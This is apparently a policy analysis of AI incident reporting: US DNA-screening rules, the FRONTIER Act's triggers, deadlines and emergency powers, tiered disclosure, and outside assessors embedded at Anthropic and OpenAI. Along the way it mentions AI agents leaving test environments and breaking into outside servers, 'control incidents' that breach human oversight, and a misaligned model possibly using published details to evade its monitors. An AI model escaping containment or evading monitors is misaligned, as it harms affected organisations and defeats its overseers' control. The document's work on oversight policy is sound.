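American policy was unsettled for most of this time. A 2024 framework told researchers with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 a presidential order told agencies to revise or replace it (ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). The replacement came 15 months late. Meanwhile, a stricter standard due on 13 October 2026 would require suppliers to screen sequences for what they do as well as what they resemble. Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government still had not issued the promised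 guidance eleven days before the deadline.

The White House published the new policy on 5 November. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how it will work once it takes full effect in October 2027. Federally funded researchers will have to buy from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must verify its customers, keep records for at least eight years and use screening that NIST, the federal standards institute, has tested. Flagged orders will go straight to federal authorities such as the FBI. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new grants for up to five years.

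NIST will also try to defeat the screening itself, so the kind of test that Microsoft ran once could become routine. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would have the money, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness as well, which would help against any pandemic, deliberate or not.

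The policy does not cover privately funded buyers, and a later administration could withdraw it. A Senate bill would make the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen (Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The House has a companion effort, and California has considered its own law. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in an open letter calling for mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Congress had not passed either bill by mid-November.

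Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own screening initiatives, but many countries still do not legally require screening. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell to American customers. Suppliers that sell only elsewhere would not have that incentive.

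## How reporting can be designed around the recipient

Microsoft's researchers had months to choose their recipients one at a time. A law or company policy has to specify recipients for incidents that nobody has seen yet, along with how much each recipient learns, how soon, and what it must do in return.

### Who should learn what

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report to governments, to one another and to independent experts. Only governments would get commercially sensitive material, such as the design of upcoming training runs and plans for using a model. All three groups would get test results, accounts of incidents and near misses, evidence of dangerous abilities and descriptions of safeguards. Rivals could then improve their precautions without learning how to copy a product, and the experts could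 advise governments on what to ask for.

Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap. For example, a new way of training a model to follow instructions may be both a safeguard that every company should adopt and a commercial advantage.

Under the principle of reciprocity, a developer receives information only if it contributes some. This gives companies a reason to contribute. But if a company doesn't, and its model shares a weakness with other models, the people who use that model bear the risk. Urgent warnings should probably go to developers that don't contribute, too.

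Under this scheme, a government recipient must be able to keep secrets, understand what it reads, respond with adequate resources and legal authority, and act impartially. The list omits speed, perhaps because the paper is mainly about informing policy, where a month's delay does little harm. Kolt and colleagues expect governments to need considerable time and talent to develop all of these abilities, and suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies receive the reports in their own fields. Several of the co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to report.

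The scheme makes no specific provision for the victim. If an agent enters a company's server, that company can often do more in the first hour than any regulator. Voluntary US guidance from October 2026 does recommend telling affected parties, according to Eurasia Review.

### Public or confidential reports

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* favours making much of this information public. It counts public information-sharing, whistleblower protections and outside evaluations among the main tools of transparency, and expects transparency to improve accountability, competition and public trust. The case for publishing is strongest where a government has few experts of its own, because academics, journalists and engineers at rival companies can read a published report at no cost to the state. They may also notice if the responsible office ignores it.

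The California experts also want a system for reporting harms that occur once a model is in use. They think existing regulators could deal with many of these harms without new powers over AI. For example, a medicines regulator could act on reports that a chatbot recommends dangerous doses, if those reports reached it.

Confidentiality can help prevent misuse, since a full account of how an agent defeated a safeguard could help someone else defeat it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) add in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, might use published details to evade its monitors. They also worry about trade secrets. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, competitors might learn its strategy and speed up their own work.

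Publicity can also make reports less candid. A company that says its models work for days without supervision invites criticism, so it may describe their work more vaguely in a public report. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted outsiders, with some facts made public after a short delay. They concede that a regulator could still object to what it reads, but that is little reason to keep the regulator uninformed.

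### Different details for different readers

Tiered disclosure is meant to combine the two approaches. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, concludes that better estimates of AI risk will depend partly on tiered disclosure. The fault tree, one of the methods the paper reviews, shows why. An engineer starts with a disaster, such as a damaged reactor core, and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it, assigning a probability to each. A regulator could use a similar tree for an AI-assisted attack to see which safeguard matters most, but an attacker could use it the same way. A public summary could therefore give the overall estimate and leave out the branches.

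The same approach works for incidents. Suppose an AI agent leaves its test environment and enters a hospital supplier's server.

| Recipient | What it learns | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier | When the agent entered, what it touched and whether it still has access | Shut the agent out and check its own records |
| The regulator | All of this, plus the model's name, the logs and any similar incidents | Decide whether the tests should continue |
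| Other developers | Which safeguard failed and how the company noticed | Check their own safeguards |
| Independent experts | Enough evidence to repeat the analysis | Challenge the company's explanation |
| The public | What happened, whom it affected and what has changed | Judge the company and the regulator |

The main weakness of tiers is that someone has to assign them. If the company assigns them alone, it can classify a fact as dangerous when it is only embarrassing.

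### What companies promise to tell governments

Companies already make voluntary promises to share risk information, but most are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Seven of the 12 scored 25% or less on how firmly they committed to sharing information with governments and other companies.

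Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored highest, at 90% each. Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than the ASL-2 standard, one of the levels in its safety policy. Google DeepMind scored 50% because it listed what it would share but identified the recipients only as "appropriate government authorities". OpenAI, which scored 10%, mentioned working with governments but didn't say what it would tell them.

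Some promises have weakened. In February 2025, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency. By August, its policy was that it "may notify" them.

These scores measure wording, and a company may do more or less than it writes. OpenAI scored 10% although it has had a testing agreement with the US government since 2024. Anthropic also replaced its policy while Stelling and colleagues were writing, so its score may be out of date.

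Still, the wording matters more now that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published policy. Unless the law also sets a minimum requirement, the fine gives developers a reason to write the vaguer "we may notify" instead of "we will notify", because failing to notify would violate only the second.

### What should trigger a report

If a law requires reports only after serious harm, most warnings will come too late to prevent the harm, but if it requires them after every odd result, the recipient will have too many to read.

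On 16 October 2026 three US agencies (NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency) proposed a category between these extremes, a type of "control incident". According to Eurasia Review, it covers significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits on their task or on human oversight without direction from an operator or an adversary. The actions of the British institute's test agents would fit this definition, and the Medicare break-in probably would too. The espionage campaign that people ran with Claude would not, so a law that used only this trigger would miss serious misuse. Someone would also have to decide which actions are "significant".

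The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, would require reporting from any developer above SB 53's computing threshold. It adopts California's four kinds of critical safety incident but drops the harm requirement for two of them, so any unauthorised access to a model's weights or any loss of control of a model would count. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly have qualified.

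But the bill does not define "loss of control". Suppose an agent reaches the internet for four seconds before a monitor stops it. If the term is read broadly, the developer must report this, and the industry might file hundreds of reports a year. If it is read narrowly, the developer can treat the incident as a successful test of its monitor, and officials never learn how often such escapes happen.

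One solution would be to require companies to give notice immediately when an agent affects anyone outside the company, and to report contained cases periodically in a table. The bill already includes quarterly summaries of internal risk like California's, and the table could go there. Officials would see the trend without opening a file on each contained case.

### One address, and then where?

The FRONTIER Act would send incident reports to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The same official would write the detailed rules and license private verifiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The most urgent cases would also go to law enforcement within 24 hours, much as in California.

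If all reports go to one office, companies don't have to work out which agency to tell. But that office will often be unable to fix the problem, so it should be required to pass the report on. The bill requires the Under Secretary to restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. It does not require anyone to alert CISA, a foreign government or the organisation that an agent has broken into. If the bill had been in force when OpenAI found the Medicare break-in, the company would probably have had to report it to the US government within 72 hours, but nobody would have been required to tell the Australian government.

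State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports. This guards against an obvious danger, which is that the Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary and might prefer not to embarrass an important industry. But every copy adds a chance of a leak. If each of $n$ offices has a probability $q$ of leaking a given report, and the leaks are independent, the probability of at least one leak is

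$$P = 1-(1-q)^n$$

If we assume $q$ is 1%, the chance is 1% for one office and about 40% for 50. A better compromise might be to send every state a short notice that an incident has occurred, and send the full file only to states with a reason to investigate.

### A quick notice and a full account

The bill gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that the incident has occurred. This is a good rule because it makes clear that a company can't wait to finish its investigation before reporting. Under this rule, OpenAI could not have spent a month checking the Medicare break-in before reporting it.

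A notice written in three days will contain gaps and mistakes. The bill lets a developer amend its report "as necessary" but sets no date for a complete one. The EU's Code of Practice handles this better, with regular updates and a final report.

The July text also requires very little information. The Under Secretary could require more by regulation but would not have to. Eurasia Review proposes a fuller record of control incidents that would be short enough to share between countries.

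| Information | Why a recipient needs it | Required by the July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the incident | To search its own records for the same period | Yes |
| Why the incident qualifies | To judge how urgent it is | Yes |
| Whether it involved internal use of a model | To know whether the public can use the model | Yes |
| The agent's task and tools | To see where it exceeded its instructions | No |
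| Effects on other people or organisations | To warn them | No |
| How the company detected and contained it | To judge whether the danger has passed | No |
| Evidence for the company's account | To check it | No |
| Conditions for restarting the work | To decide whether they are strict enough | No |

The proposed record would separate what the agent did from theories about why. An agent's fluent explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, so investigators would need logs and accounts from the people affected.

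Such records cost money, and if only the largest companies can afford to keep them, smaller developers will find and share fewer failures. Eurasia Review suggests common templates and shared test facilities. Splitting the record would also help. The first notice could cover the date, the effects on others and whether the danger has passed, and the rest could follow after the company investigates.

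### Making it safe to report

A company that reports an incident may be giving evidence to people who can sue it. Under the FRONTIER Act, those people could include attorneys general from every state that opts in. The bill exempts verifiers' assessments from freedom-of-information requests but not incident reports, though existing trade-secret exemptions might cover parts of the reports.

The incentive can be written as a comparison. Let $L_r$ be what the incident costs the company if it reports it, $L_s$ the cost if someone else exposes it, $q$ the chance that someone does, and $F$ the fine for failing to report. A company that cares only about money will report if

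$$L_r < q\,(L_s + F)$$

Suppose the incident would cost the company $10 million either way and the chance of exposure is 20%. The fine must then exceed $40 million. The bill allows up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, so even at the maximum rate the company would have to expect a fine for more than 40 days of silence. If a legal protection halved the cost of a self-reported incident, a fine of just over $15 million would be enough. With no protection but a 50% chance of exposure, the fine would have to exceed only $10 million.

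All the amounts except the daily fine are invented, but the comparison suggests that lawmakers should care at least as much about detection as about penalties. Auditors and employees raise the chance of detection. The bill lets any member of the public, including a company's staff, report an incident confidentially, but the July text does not protect employees from being fired for doing so.

Protection for companies that report could be narrow, like the rules that Australia's review recommended as a model. It could limit how officials use the report itself but leave them free to prove the same facts from other records. This avoids most of the problem usually raised against protecting companies, that they could escape the consequences of negligence by confessing.

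### A duty to answer

The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to review every report from a developer. The Under Secretary "may" review reports from members of the public, so an employee's warning could go unread. The bill sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require a reply to anyone.

The bill does set deadlines for almost everyone else. A very large developer has 14 days to tell its verifier how it will carry out the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier has seven days to judge the answer. The bill also sets a deadline for the government when a company is waiting, giving the Commerce Secretary 14 days to rule on a company's request to lift an emergency order.

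A similar duty for incident reports could require the office to name a responsible official within two days. The office would then have ten more days to tell the developer in writing whether it was taking action, passing the report on or closing the case, and why. The car safety panel that decided in 2007 not to investigate GM's air bags left no record of its reasons. A written reply would have given someone else a chance to spot the mistake, though it would not have guaranteed a better decision. The bill's annual report to Congress has to cover the incidents reviewed but not what officials did about them, so an annual count of how many reports led to action would also be useful.

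A deadline is no help to an office without enough staff. If an office can assess $\mu$ reports a week and receives $\lambda$, and both vary randomly in the way that simple queueing models assume, the average time from arrival to assessment is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}$$

An office that can assess five reports a week and receives four will take one week on average to answer each one. If it receives 4.8, it will take five weeks. A 20% increase in reports makes the delay five times as long, so over-reporting is more dangerous than it looks for an office near capacity. Staff under a strict deadline might respond by sending form letters. The law should therefore fund the office for more reports than it expects and let it answer minor ones in batches.

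### Emergency orders

After assessing a report, a recipient may need to stop what a company is doing. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a model, in two stages.

| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| What the Secretary needs | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | A written finding that gives the facts and reasons |
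| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days | 90 days, renewable with a new finding |
| How the developer can object | A hearing, with a decision within 30 days of the request | A case in the federal district court in Washington |

A developer that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who disobeyed wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary would normally have to notify the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if the danger was too imminent to wait.

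Requiring a finding brings expertise into the decision. If the Secretary had published relevant test methods, officials would have to apply them before issuing a final order. The Secretary would also have to consult the Under Secretary, who could not block the order. No other federal official, including the president, could use other powers to restrict a model on this ground. If these rules had applied in June, the government would have had to follow them to justify its ban on Anthropic's models by an imminent catastrophe. It could still have used its export powers for other reasons.

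The threshold is high, since "catastrophic" means much the same as in SB 53: more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Even if a developer reported repeated break-ins, the Secretary would have no emergency power to stop the tests unless the pattern pointed to a catastrophe. California's proposed shutdown power would also cover a serious risk of losing human control.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praised the bill but asked for tools to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. An order to repair a specific safeguard within 30 days, for example, would cost a company much less than a suspension, so officials could reasonably issue one on weaker evidence. But inexperienced officials might order the wrong repair, and the company would carry it out instead of a better one.

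The warning system for these powers is also narrow. Verifiers must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the only developers that have to hire a verifier are "very large" ones, meaning those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An incident report from a smaller company would stop at the Under Secretary's office unless someone there decided to pass it on.

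### Whether the bill will become law

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill on 23 July. It contains the main safety provisions of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing there in November.

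The sponsors have had to reconsider the bill's effect on state laws. The July text would stop states from imposing their own transparency, outside audit and incident reporting requirements on developers. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a version that would preserve stronger state laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. That version would also create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The power to order corrections is close to what Fathom wanted. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

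Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by 2 December (Keith, 2026, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The bill will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress convenes on 3 January, though its sponsors could reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, and may hold out for stricter rules. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that a Republican president makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

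The July bill would take time to work even if it passed tomorrow. It gives the Under Secretary 180 days to both set up the reporting system and write the rules for verifiers. Very large developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the first suitable one getting its licence. If the rules and that licence took the full 180 days, the hiring deadline would fall about 18 months after the law passed. The bill provides no money for reading incident reports. Because its limits on state laws have no start date, California's reporting duty could lapse months before a federal office was ready to replace it. Trahan's revision would reduce that danger, and a simple clause keeping state duties in force until the federal system opens could remove it.

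### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outsiders work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic said that six people from METR now had access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI named METR and three other assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally.

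| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI | Verifiers under the July bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with OpenAI | Unredacted records, staff and systems on request |
| Company's control over publication | No veto, but it can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and ask for delays | It can redact the public version, but officials can see the full one |
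| Power to order changes | None | None | None, but they must refer imminent catastrophic risks |

An embedded assessor can report a problem much sooner after discovery, because the report does not have to wait for the company to decide that the problem is worth disclosing. The assessor can also look for problems where no incident has occurred. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. Outsiders could not have found these weaknesses by using the public product.

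The right to publish is an advance, since none of the 12 companies whose policies Stelling and colleagues reviewed promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. But a redaction can still remove the detail that another developer or a regulator needs. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials who thought a verifier's public report was too heavily redacted could ask the Under Secretary to review it within 30 days.

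Anthropic likens its METR assessors to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is fair about access but misleading about authority, because bank examiners work for a regulator that can penalise the bank, while METR works at the company's invitation. If Anthropic ignored a finding, METR could publish a critical report, which might embarrass the company into acting, but METR could not stop a release.

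Working alongside a company's staff could also make assessors more sympathetic to it, and an assessor that wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful. The bill's verifiers would have a similar problem, because the companies they judge would choose and pay them. The bill would require rules on conflicts of interest and let the Under Secretary revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved proved unsafe. But it would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which would remove one reason to be strict.

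There are few assessors. METR works inside both companies, and the British institute planned to have it review the July incident there. California's adviser on incident reports used to work for METR. Its staff probably understand these systems as well as any outsiders do, but if they share a blind spot, several of the main checks on AI companies will have it too. If one of them reported a dangerous fault to the federal government now, no official would have a specific duty to read the report.
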